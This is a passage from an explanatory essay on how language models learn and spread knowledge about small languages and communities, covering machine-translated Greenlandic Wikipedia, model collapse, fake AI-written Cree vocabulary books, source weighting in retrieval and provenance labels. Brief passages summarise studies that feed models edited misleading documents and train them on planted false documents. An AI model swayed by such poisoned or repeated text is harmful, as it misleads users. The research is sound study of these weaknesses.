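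Step 1 is well documented in Greenlandic. There is good general evidence for step 2, since developers rely heavily on Wikipedia and collect much of the rest of the web. But most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely confirm that a particular model learned from a particular Wikipedia edition.

Each step has some support, but the complete circle is still an inference. Step 3 is plausible because models in experiments have learned false mathematics and false cake recipes from their training text. However, neither DW nor MF-W traces a Greenlandic mistake from a web page into a model. For step 4, people certainly used newer tools to write Greenlandic pages, but those tools may have been poor simply because they had so little Greenlandic to learn from.

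The damage from a complete loop would depend on how much human writing stayed in the corpus. Suppose a model reproduces errors at the rate at which they occur in its training text, and also makes a new error in 10% of the sentences that it would otherwise get right. If human text is free of errors, m is the share of the corpus that earlier models wrote, and e is the error rate in that share, then the next model's error rate is

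0.1 + 0.9 × m × e

If this is repeated many times, the error rate settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9m), where m is the machine-written share of the corpus. The rate stays at 10% if the corpus has no machine text, but rises to 18% if machines wrote half of it and 53% if they wrote nine-tenths. If there is no human text, it climbs towards 100%.

English has so much human writing that a few thousand bad pages hardly change m, the machine-made share of the corpus. In a language with only a few thousand pages online, they could change it completely. Better software would still help a great deal. If the rate of new errors fell from 10% to 1%, a corpus that was nine-tenths machine-made would lead to an error rate of about 9%. This arithmetic ignores that developers could also filter out the worst pages.

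### How rare words and endings disappear

Machine-made text can also impoverish a language even when it contains no mistakes. In *model collapse*, models learn from text that they or other models produced, and uncommon words and constructions gradually drop out. Vanmassenhove (2025) argues in *Losing our Tail, Again* that this threatens both the variety within languages and the survival of the smallest ones.

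Rare forms can vanish by chance. Imagine a verb ending that people use once in 10,000 sentences, and a model that matches this frequency exactly. If the model writes 10,000 sentences, the chance that none of them contains the ending is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

A new model trained only on those sentences would have no evidence that the ending exists. With 100,000 sentences, the chance of losing the ending is only about 0.005%. A small language loses its rare forms sooner because each generation of text is smaller.

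Sampling settings that favour likely options speed this up. At a temperature of 0.5, a common form that leads a rarer one by 4 to 1 in the training text leads by 16 to 1 in the output. If the next model is trained on that output and sampled at the same temperature, the lead becomes 256 to 1.

In Vanmassenhove's clearest example, from experiments published in 2021, systems translating into French rendered the English word "president" as the masculine *président* too often and the feminine *présidente* too rarely, and the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared. Rare forms can therefore be lost even in a language with far more text than Greenlandic.

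Other evidence is more mixed. Vanmassenhove cites work by Guo and colleagues in which post-training on instructions made a model's vocabulary more varied but its sentence structures and meanings less varied. In experiments with artificial languages, those that models developed among themselves had less variation than those that people developed. The difference shrank when people and models worked together.

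The loss of variety is hard to measure. A model has learned from millions of writers, so one of its texts may use a wider vocabulary than a text by one person. The sameness is only visible across many texts, but translation quality is usually scored one text at a time.

*Losing our Tail, Again* is a position paper, and its claim that minority languages will be harmed most is an assumption based on how little of their text is online. Complete loss would also require developers to discard the human text or swamp it with machine-made text. If they keep an elder's recorded stories in the corpus, any rare word endings in those stories remain there, although a model may seldom use them.

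Vanmassenhove acknowledges that some researchers would see a more uniform language as more efficient. Speakers sometimes want uniformity too. Plains Cree teachers in Canada, for example, have spent decades developing a standard way of writing their language. But they chose that standard, whereas a model's output tends toward whichever forms happened to be most common in its training text.

### Fake vocabulary books

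People have also sold what appears to be machine-made text to learners. A series of books on Amazon with nearly identical covers offered the most frequently used words of Plains Cree, Ojibwe, Blackfoot and other Indigenous languages for 45 to 65 Canadian dollars each. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* reports that the Indigenous broadcaster could find no trace of Thomas Bear, the expert who supposedly wrote the Plains Cree books. Kevin Lewis, who teaches Plains Cree, had never heard of Bear, though most instructors in the field know one another. Lewis found that most words in the sample pages were mistranslated or made up. One book was devoted to adjectives, which Lewis says don't fully exist in Cree.

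The linguist Antti Arppe checked sample entries from the series for common Plains Cree verbs and nouns. Five of the eight verbs and three of the seven nouns were entirely wrong, as Arppe (2024), in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, reports. Some of the entries were as follows:

| Cree word | Meaning in the book | Meaning according to Arppe |
|---|---|---|
| *miyo* | do | good, well |
| *itêw* | be | speaks to someone |
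| *mîcisow* | get | has a meal |
| *amisk* | time | beaver |
| *êkwa* | thing | and |
| *nâpêw* | man | man |

Most of these are real Cree words with the wrong meanings, which makes the mistakes hard for a beginner to spot. The example sentences also put Cree words into English patterns, such as using a separate pronoun for "I" where Cree marks the person on the verb.

Nobody has proved that a language model wrote the books. Three AI detectors rated the introduction to the adjectives book as 100% machine-written, but such tools are unreliable. Arppe feared that someone had scraped his group's dictionary, then found that ChatGPT could produce similar material from a one-line request. AI is therefore a likely source, though a person could also have written the books carelessly from a word list.

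ChatGPT's answers also contradicted one another. It translated *pākwāhk* as "to run" in one list of common verbs and "to play" in the next. It translated *mīcisow* as "to eat" in both lists, which is close to correct, but as "good" in a list of adjectives. Someone who asked several times would have reason to be suspicious, but someone who buys a book sees only one of the guesses, printed under an expert's name.

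Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates work on the Ojibwe language for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought the Ojibwe verb book and found it "riddled with inaccurate translations". She told Becking, in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, that learners who trust such a book later have to unlearn what it taught them. Many families lost these languages because residential schools punished children for speaking them, so a learner may have no relative who can point out the mistakes.

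Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text. It removed the adjectives book and several others after APTN asked about them, but similar titles stayed on sale, and the Ojibwe series came back under new listings.

Arppe used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may do much better. People who work on these languages remain doubtful. In June 2026 the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project published a joint statement with Pine (2026), *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*. They write that, to their knowledge, almost no AI technology yet works as well in any Indigenous language as it does in English, and that sales demonstrations may use English without mentioning this gap. They give no test results, however, and a tool that works less well than it does in English can still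 be useful.

Results from larger languages, such as Gemini's multiple-choice scores in Igbo, are more encouraging. But Igbo has roughly 500 times as many speakers as Greenlandic, and choosing an answer is easier than writing a correct article.

### Is imperfect text better than none?

Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) points out that some of the people who fill small Wikipedias with translations are trying to help. They have a reasonable case, because without text a language is invisible to search engines and models. A rough article also gives a speaker something to correct, which may be less daunting than an empty page, and Wikipedia has always depended on editors improving one another's work.

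A model can learn even from faulty text. Suppose people have written ten sentences containing the right Greenlandic word for "harbour", and volunteers add 90 machine-translated sentences, of which 36 use the right word. The training data then contains the right word 46 times instead of ten, which should make it easier to learn, and scattered mistakes in the other 54 sentences would do little to displace it.

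But if the software uses the same wrong word every time, that word leads by 54 to 46. Translation programs tend to repeat their mistakes, so this case is probably more realistic for a Wikipedia that outsiders filled using one or two of them.

The argument about correction also depends on having someone to make the corrections. English Wikipedia had many editors who could read its articles as it grew from about 25,000 in 2002 to more than a million in 2006, whereas the Greenlandic edition had only Wehr. A person can paste in a translation in a minute, but a competent reader needs far longer to check it and might have preferred to write something new. Until someone checks the page, learners and crawlers may both treat it as good Greenlandic.

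This objection doesn't apply to translations that a speaker corrects before publishing them. The best use of the software may be to give fluent writers a first draft, provided they choose the subjects and are free to throw the draft away.

The Wikipedia in Nawat, a language spoken mainly in El Salvador, shows that a small edition can recover from neglect. It spent 16 years in Wikimedia's Incubator, where trial editions must show that they are viable and that the language community wants them. It was dormant for much of that time, until a local group revived it by recruiting and training contributors, according to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026). It became an official edition in January 2026, four months after the decision to close the Greenlandic one. The remaining Greenlandic articles were to move to the same Incubator, where Greenlandic speakers could resume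 work on them.

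## Which sources models follow when documents conflict

Retrieval can supply a community's written account to a model when it answers a question, without a developer having to train a new model on it. A search program finds the passages that best match the user's question, in a chosen collection or on the web, and places them in the prompt, so the model predicts its answer from a text that includes them. In the river town, retrieving the townspeople's newsletter could make the model much more likely to give the debts explanation, even though 80 of the 100 documents in the training corpus describe the boat ceremony as a funeral.

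This works best if the program searches only the townspeople's own documents. A search of the open web may also return the museum's label and several guidebooks, and the answer then depends on which source the model follows.

### How easily a document overrides what a model has learned

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context to the prompt reduced accuracy to 33.8%. In the paper's main experiments, adding a single wrong answer from another speaker reduced accuracy less, to 82% for facts that the model could connect to many related facts and 71% for facts that it knew more or less in isolation.

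Much of what a model has learned about a small community is probably of the isolated kind. This would make it easy for the townspeople's newsletter to displace the funeral story, but also for a carelessly written web page to displace something the model had learned correctly.

Changing the instructions isn't enough to make models use documents safely, because telling a model to favor documents also makes it easier to mislead when a document is wrong. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tested 15 systems on documents in which one statement had been edited to support a wrong answer. The systems were more easily misled when the prompt gave priority to the documents than when it let them rely on what they had learned, by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on average.

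*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt an error from a document more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. The model learned in training that the ceremony is a funeral, so it would be more likely to accept that mistake from a guidebook than a new one.

### Invented people and invented sources

Real disputes are a poor test of which sources a model follows, since its training may already favour one side. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by using fictional people, buildings and organisations. They changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. For example, two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim differ only in her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. They also invented the sources, which were government agencies,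 newspapers, named people and social media users. Thirteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters had to choose between the two values.

A model's preference for a source is the change in probability that the source labels cause:

preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 52% when neither table has a source, and 66% when the 1986 date comes from a civil registry and the 1987 date from a social media user. The model's preference for the registry is the difference, 14 points. Subtracting the 52% removes the effect of any tendency to favor one date regardless of its source. Schuster and colleagues also showed the models every pair of tables in both orders, because many models tend to choose a table by its position.

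All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. The models' combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

Models also favoured more popular sources. A newspaper with a circulation of at least 25,000 had more influence than one with at most 5,000, and social media users with more followers had more influence than those with fewer. Most models slightly favoured academics, women and older people, and newspapers from the same place as the person or building in question.

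These results come from multiple-choice questions in English, which models from 2024 and early 2025 answered without reasoning first. A model writing freely might give both versions, as most answers about disputed inventions did. But when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, even though nothing in the tables could resolve the conflict.

### Repetition reverses the ranking

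Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against two identical tables from social media, the lowest-ranked source. All 13 models now favoured the social media version, and the average preference shifted by 33.9 points.

Two further tests suggest that the models were responding mainly to repeated text, and much less to agreement between two witnesses, which could have been a reasonable basis for the shift. When both tables came from the same user, the shift was almost as large, at 30.0 points, even though there was only one witness. When two different users appeared as joint sources of a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models kept their preference for the government.

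Repetition can also have a much larger effect than the source preference it overturns. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 preferred a government agency over a social media user by 3.4 points, while repetition shifted the result by 33.2 points.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, studied the same problem with news reports. In a sample of 200,000 English articles, software matched 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared owners and syndication. They then asked four models whether false claims about invented people were true, after showing them one or more reports of each claim. The models accepted these percentages of the claims:

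| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical copies, from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three different wordings, from three outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three identical copies, with a note that they reprint one story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

Copies had a large effect on the two small models. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was within chance variation, but that model accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. Rewording a story therefore made it more convincing without adding any support for it. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that redundant paraphrases can sway a model's answers. The effect was weaker when other documents openly disagreed, and larger models tended to change their answers less.

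Repeating a document doesn't always increase its influence. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 accepted fewer claims after ten identical copies than after three, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models strongly discount exact repetition. Five word-for-word copies of a travel guide might therefore mislead a model less than five rewritten versions.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

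Telling a model to assess its sources and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with further training, which they tried on the small Gemma model.

They made two copies of the model. One, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw each conflict without repetition. The other, the student, saw every conflict twice, once in that form and once with one table repeated, and learned to give the same probabilities as the teacher both times:

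loss = 0.2 × (difference from teacher, no repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from teacher, one table repeated)

This training, together with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in conflicts between a government source and an unnamed one, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. In conflicts between government and social media, the effect fell by 78.3%. The training examples had included only newspapers and named people, so the student model had learned something more general than how to treat particular sources.

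But it learned to reproduce whatever ranking the teacher had. In the river town example, such training would stop the model from favoring a guidebook because it had been copied. It would not help a townsperson whose account conflicts with a government tourism office's, and might make the model follow the office more consistently. When government and social media sources conflicted, the preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

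### When a described method outweighs three other sources

A lone source can sometimes prevail over a majority. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, an analyst puts a company's customer retention at 75%, while a senior colleague, a bank and a client give figures that average 46%. The model then makes its own estimate, and an index shows how far it follows the analyst:

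index = (model's estimate − 46) / (75 − 46)

An estimate of 46% scores 0, 60.5% scores 0.5 and 75% scores 1.

When nobody else supported the analyst, a number given without a method had almost no influence. The same number had far more influence when the analyst described a plausible method, such as using 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts, and more still when the analyst added a margin of error. With both, the average index across three subjects ranged from 0.24 for Qwen to 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jargon that didn't fit the task had little effect, so the models weren't simply following whoever sounded technical.

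However, the models hardly checked the numbers. In another version, the analyst reported a range of 74.97% to 75.03%, which is more than 50 times narrower than 2,400 accounts could justify. Across the three subjects, impossible statistics like this one produced about 74% of the extra influence that valid statistics did. Opus 4.5 always spotted the impossible range when it reviewed the analyst's claim alone, but its average index was nearly the same with impossible statistics (0.67) as with valid ones (0.68).

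Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models can detect such errors but don't do so when they combine sources. This conclusion fits the retention example better than the marketing one, where the models identified the flaw at most 23% of the time even in isolation. They also report that a checklist naming the exact errors made models sceptical of good and bad statistics alike. In their figures, though, Opus 4.5 was more sceptical of the bad ones, with its index falling to 0.28 for impossible statistics but only to 0.50 for valid ones.

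When other sources agreed with the analyst, presentation seemed to matter much less, though the index is also less sensitive in that case. Presentation therefore matters most for a source that no other source supports, as is often true of a minority account.

### The SMeL Test

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models can ignore bad sources, a skill they call media literacy. They used a language model to write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, the forums Reddit and 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed rants. Each document came with a matching web address or a label marking its source as unknown, and the prompt warned the models being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

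The test has three tasks. In the first, only a bad source contains the answer, and the model should decline to give it. In the second, a good and a bad source contradict each other. In the third, the model writes a summary and should leave out anything found only in the bad source. Some of the failure rates were as follows:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline an answer found only in fan fiction | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
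| Follow *Britannica* over fan fiction | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Follow *Britannica* over Reddit | 27.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Leave fan fiction out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |
| Leave Reddit out of a summary | 60.2% | 57.3% | 60.8% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the encyclopedia when it conflicted with another source, but almost never declined to answer when fan fiction was the only source. All the models could identify the better sources when asked directly, so they had the relevant knowledge but often didn't apply it. Several generations of models have appeared since, and they may make these errors much less often.

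The first row is partly hopeful for minority knowledge. If an elder's interview is the only retrieved document about a creek's name, a model will probably repeat what the elder said, no matter how low it ranks interviews. But it would probably also repeat the fake Cree vocabulary books if they were the only documents retrieved.

The second task is less reassuring because it counts following the encyclopedia as correct. That is fair for the invented agencies because the test's designers decided which source was right. But in the river town, the encyclopedia copied the ethnographer's mistake, so a model that learned to do well on this task might be more likely to call the ceremony a funeral.

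### An elder and five copies of a travel guide

Suppose a visitor asks why the town carries an empty boat through the streets. The search returns six passages. In one, an interview on the town's website, an elder explains that the boat marks the settling of debts. The other five, all based on one travel guide, call the ceremony a funeral.

The five pages should count as one source, because they all copy the same travel guide. Suppose that the funeral and the debts are the only possible explanations and equally likely at the start, and that a travel guide is right about local customs 65% of the time and an elder 90%. The guide's account multiplies the odds on the funeral by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and the elder's account divides them by 0.90/0.10, or 9. The odds on the funeral are therefore 1.86 to 9, a probability of about 17%.

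A system that mistook the pages for independent reports would raise the guide's odds to the fifth power. The odds on the funeral would become 1.86⁵/9, or about 2.5 to 1. Its probability would rise to 71%, and the system would favor the guide's account over the elder's without any new evidence.

None of these experiments used an elder, an oral account or any real minority source, so any prediction about this case is an inference. The elder would probably count as an individual, near the bottom of Schuster and colleagues' ranking. The small preferences for local newspapers and older people might help the elder a little, but repetition would favour the guide, especially if the five pages used different words. The elder might do better by explaining how they know, for example by describing the account books in which households record that day's payments, but this is also a guess because Pradhan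 and Goley tested only statistical methods.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) studies one remedy, which is to group the passages by origin before the model sees them. Medical reviewers similarly treat a clinical study as one piece of evidence however many reports describe it, as *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) explains. When Metales and colleagues showed Phi-4 only one report from each group of detected copies, the share of copied false claims it accepted fell to 9%, from between 57% and 67%.

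Copies are hard to find. Software that compares wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second method, which checks whether a report adds new names, dates or numbers, caught 81% to 91% of such rewrites. But it recognised only 17% of pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add details. It would probably also miss travel writers who take their material from a guidebook and add the price of a hotel room.

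Telling the model to count each source once is simpler, but it can make answers worse. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four recent models six reports, three from each of two sources, and stated how closely the errors within each source were related. Three agreeing reports are worth three independent ones if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and one if they are copies. When errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count each source once in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse because they had been almost perfectly accurate without it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction hurt accuracy when errors were unrelated and helped when the reports were copies. Web pages don't state how their errors are related, so a developer would have to estimate this first.

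Even with perfect grouping, the model would still have to choose between one guide and one elder. Its answer would then depend on how it ranks sources and on the funeral story it learned in training.

### When institutions and majorities are good guides

Schuster and colleagues mostly asked about facts such as dates of birth, budgets and headquarters. Institutions keep records of these, so it is sensible for a model to follow a civil registry over an anonymous user. Medical claims are similar. If a Siddha practitioner and a body that reviews clinical trials disagree about whether a preparation shrinks tumours, a model should normally follow the trials.

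A majority is a good guide if its members are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If five visitors each ask different townspeople about the boat, and each has a 65% chance of understanding the answer, the majority will be right 76% of the time. If the other four copy the first, the majority will be right only 65% of the time. If each visitor has only a 40% chance of understanding, the majority of five independent visitors will be right 32% of the time, which is worse than relying on one visitor. In that case, more outside sources would make a model more confident in the wrong explanation.

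Institutions fail in a similar way when they rely on outsiders' accounts, as the museum and the encyclopedia did. They may also have reasons to leave things out. A government's account of its residential schools could be less reliable than a former pupil's testimony about what happened there. Schuster and colleagues note that individuals from marginalised groups can be more credible than institutions on such matters and may get drowned out. The researchers don't recommend a fixed ranking of sources.

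The ranking also depends on labels, which a community can sometimes choose. If the town council published the elder's interview under its own name, a model might treat it as a government source and give the same words more weight. This would help only communities that have such an institution and trust it to speak for them.

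## Recording where training text came from

A label such as "civil registry" affects how a model weighs a document in its prompt, but most models were trained on text without such labels. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that during pretraining a model has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. It also rarely sees two documents on the same subject together, so it can easily miss contradictions between them.

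Provenance is the record of who produced a text, where and when. "Provenance tracking" can mean two different remedies. One places that record before each document during pretraining, so that the model can learn which accounts go with which sources. The other searches for the training documents behind a finished answer. The word "provenance" is also used in work that concerns only retrieval. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cite sentences from documents supplied with the question, and found that models handle direct quotation much better than claims that need inference.

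### When does the school year start?

A model that answers "September" is right for the United States but wrong for Australia, India and Japan. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) argues that the model has probably learned the other dates too, but not which date belongs to which country.

The researchers trained models from scratch on English-language news from 18 countries. In the labelled version, each article began with its web address, country and continent. An article from Japan might start with "URL news.example/jp/article/12345", "COUNTRY Japan" and "CONTINENT Asia", followed by the headline and the text. For each labelled model, they trained an unlabelled model with the same design on the same collection of articles, using the same number of tokens (41.9 billion).

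Frequency matching explains why this could work. In the river town example, funeral documents outnumber debt documents by 80 to 20. But if every document begins with its web address, and only townspeople write for the town newsletter, the ideal predictor assigns debts a probability of 100% after the newsletter's address. The address works like the newsletter's name in the cloth-tree example, except that a developer adds an address to every document.

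The test included 1,700 questions that leave out the country on purpose. One asks what a news report would call full-day kindergarten for four- and five-year-olds. The answer is "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States. The researchers put each question to the model twice, once with each country's label, and counted a paired switch only if both of these held:

score("JK-SK", given Canada) > score("Pre-K-K", given Canada)

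score("Pre-K-K", given the US) > score("JK-SK", given the US)

The score is the average log-probability per token. A model that always prefers the American term gets half of the answers right but never switches. The switching rates were as follows:

| Where the model received the country | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| With the question only | 6.04% | 21.36% |
| With the question and throughout training | 7.78% | 24.13% |

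Labels in training therefore added 1.74 and 2.77 points, or about 30 and 47 questions out of 1,700. Most of the switching came from naming the country in the prompt. Even the best rate is low, since choosing each country's answer by coin toss would produce a correct switch 25% of the time.

Accuracy on these questions rose more, by 6.7 points in the smaller model and 9.2 in the larger. But this compares models that had labels in both training and use with models that had them in neither, so the gain includes the benefit of simply naming the country.

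Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with model size. Their evidence is weak, because they trained each model once and gave the larger ones a firmer instruction, "Answer for Sri Lanka, not a different country". An ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, did as well without this training. It changed its answer on about 25% of the questions when the prompt named the country.

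The labels may also help with topics other than news. On BLEnD's questions about everyday life, the larger model gained 13.5 points, again compared with having no labels at either stage.

### The web address matters most

The web address alone improved predictions of new articles nearly as much as all three labels together. Country and continent names helped less on their own and added little when combined with the address. About 43% of the addresses contained a country code, such as the ending ".uk", and an address also identifies the publication.

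The next experiment left one continent at a time out of the training data. A model trained on three continents predicted articles from the fourth less well than one trained on all four, whether or not it had labels. Labels therefore can't replace missing text, though they can organise the text a model is trained on.

### Labels that group documents

Metadata conditioning means placing source information before documents in pretraining, and it appeals to developers mainly because it makes training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. After training on 160 billion tokens, their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained without the names scored 55.7% with the same amount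 of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding the names reduced the data needed by a third.

The unlabelled final stage matters. A model that saw labels throughout training fell to 50.3% when the researchers tested it without them.

Replacing every website's name with a random string gave the same 56.7%. The model therefore benefits from labels that show which documents come from the same site, even when the labels don't indicate whether that site is an encyclopedia or a forum. Keeping only the names of the biggest sites lost some of the gain, so labels for rarely seen sites also helped.

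Labelling training documents with broad categories doesn't seem to help a model learn faster. In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), adding each document's full web address let a model reach after 60 billion tokens the performance that a model trained without labels reached after 100 billion. A detailed quality score did the same. Neither a three-level quality score nor a label sorting documents into 576 combinations of topic and format brought any noticeable benefit.

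Some developers already use such labels. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the openly released model of that name was trained on examples that began with their content type, language, domain and source. The stated aim was to make text easier to predict, which doesn't require the labels to record who wrote a document.

Labels can also change what a trained model produces. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before common-sense questions, their model answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 53.6% when they used the address of the forum 4chan. A visitor to the river town could put the newsletter's address before a question about the boat, but few visitors would know it. Without the address, the ideal predictor again gives 80% for the funeral. Someone has to choose a label each time, or build a system that asks the question under several labels and reports each account.

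### When the question gives too few clues

Training with labels can make a model worse at working out the source for itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed this with artificial languages. Five choices between two sets of rules determined the grammar of each sequence, which gave 2⁵, or 32, possible grammars. Labels revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices, and half of the training sequences had no label. The researchers then gave each model the start of a new sequence without a label and checked whether it could finish it grammatically:

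| Choices revealed by training labels | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens given | 25 tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Models trained with the fuller labels almost always failed when given only five tokens. During training they could often get the grammar from the label, so they had less practice at guessing it from the first few tokens than models trained without labels, which had to learn to do so. With 25 tokens, the labelled models did at least as well as the unlabelled ones.

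Real language is much richer than these grammars, and Gao and colleagues found gains on ordinary tests after their unlabelled final stage. But questions about minority knowledge are often short, and one like "Why do they carry an empty boat?" contains little that would point a model towards the townspeople's writing.

### Local publishers and local authors

A label that records where a text came from doesn't identify who wrote it. Suppose 30 of the 80 funeral documents come from the river town, because the museum, hotels and tourist office publish there. A label naming the town would cover those 30 documents as well as the townspeople's 20. With that label, the probability of the debts explanation would rise from 20% to 40%, but the funeral would still be the more likely answer. The label would also miss an account of the ceremony written by a townsperson who had moved abroad.

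The most specific labels in *MAPLE* are countries. "Canada" would cover both a Cree community's newsletter and a Toronto newspaper's report on that community. The web address could separate these two because they have different publishers, but it wouldn't separate a Cree writer from a visiting reporter in the same newspaper.

Language labels have the same weakness. On Greenlandic Wikipedia, they would have marked outsiders' machine translations as Greenland's own text.

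### Can labels teach a model whom to trust?

A model might learn from labels which sources are reliable, as well as which documents belong together. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a small effect of this kind. They gave famous people random aliases and further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions stating whom an alias referred to and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training text, and those with the second never did.

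In a second round of training, the model saw only new definitions. It relied more on those that began with the first string, although nothing in the second round showed that they were more accurate. But in a more direct test of whom an alias referred to, the model did even better with definitions that began with an unfamiliar third string, which the researchers could not explain.

A source counts as "reliable" here if it agreed with the rest of the training text. In the river town, the encyclopedia agrees with the museum and the guidebooks, while the newsletter contradicts most of what the model has read about the ceremony. If the effect carries over to cases like this, training could teach the model to learn more from the encyclopedia than from the newsletter.

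Stating that a document is wrong may not help much either. Slocum and colleagues put a notice before their false training documents saying that someone had inserted them to make models believe something false. When asked, the model easily identified the documents as untrustworthy from the notice, but training on them still led it to treat most of their claims as true. Such warnings weakened this effect only for the most implausible claims. A developer who labelled the guidebooks "unreliable on local customs" might therefore end up with a model that calls the ceremony a funeral.

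### Matching an answer word for word

The second remedy, training-data attribution, is meant to identify the documents that influenced an answer after the model has produced it. The most direct method is to search the training data for identical wording. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that compares an answer with the full training data of the open OLMo models, several trillion tokens, and displays matching passages within seconds. This method works only if the developer has made the training text searchable.

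Exact matching fails when a model paraphrases its source. If the newsletter contains "the boat leaves empty because nobody owes anything" and the model outputs "the ceremony marks the settling of debts", the two share no distinctive phrase. Computer code poses a similar problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming a program's variables broke its text into short fragments that many documents shared, so *OLMoTrace* no longer ranked the true source first. A method that compared overlapping sets of features worked much better on longer passages.

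Finding a training passage identical to the model's answer doesn't prove that the model learned the answer there, either. The funeral story appears in 80 documents, some of them near-copies. Removing one guidebook would lower the ideal predictor's probability only from 80% to 79.8% (79/99), so no single document is responsible. When an elder's interview contains the only explanation of a rock's name, the source is clearer, because without that interview the model would have nothing to learn from.

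Other methods try to measure directly how training documents influence a model's answers. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust a model slightly to make an answer more or less likely, then look for training documents that become easier or harder for the model to predict. They still describe finding the most influential documents as a fundamental open problem.

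### Ten candidates from an invented encyclopedia

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested methods for tracing answers to their sources, using cases where they already knew the right source. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events with the help of language models, then further trained nine open models on them. They then asked questions about the articles and had several methods rank documents by how likely they were to support each answer.

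To prevent easy matches, they added decoys that kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but removed or changed the fact in question. They also put many of the questions in roundabout ways. The measure was Recall@10, the percentage of answers for which a correct document, or a faithful paraphrase of it, was among the top ten:

| How the researchers asked the question | Best existing search method | New trained ranker |
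|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| With many words replaced | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The new ranker learned from examples to separate documents that support an answer from documents that merely resemble it. It was a clear improvement, but it still left the right document out of the top ten almost half of the time on average, and it failed more than four times out of five on indirect questions.

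Ranking documents from real corpora would be harder, because in this test the ranker chose among thousands of documents instead of billions and had learned from thousands of answers whose sources the researchers already knew. Li and colleagues also warn that a high rank shows only that a document supports an answer, not that it caused the answer.

### A model that names its own source

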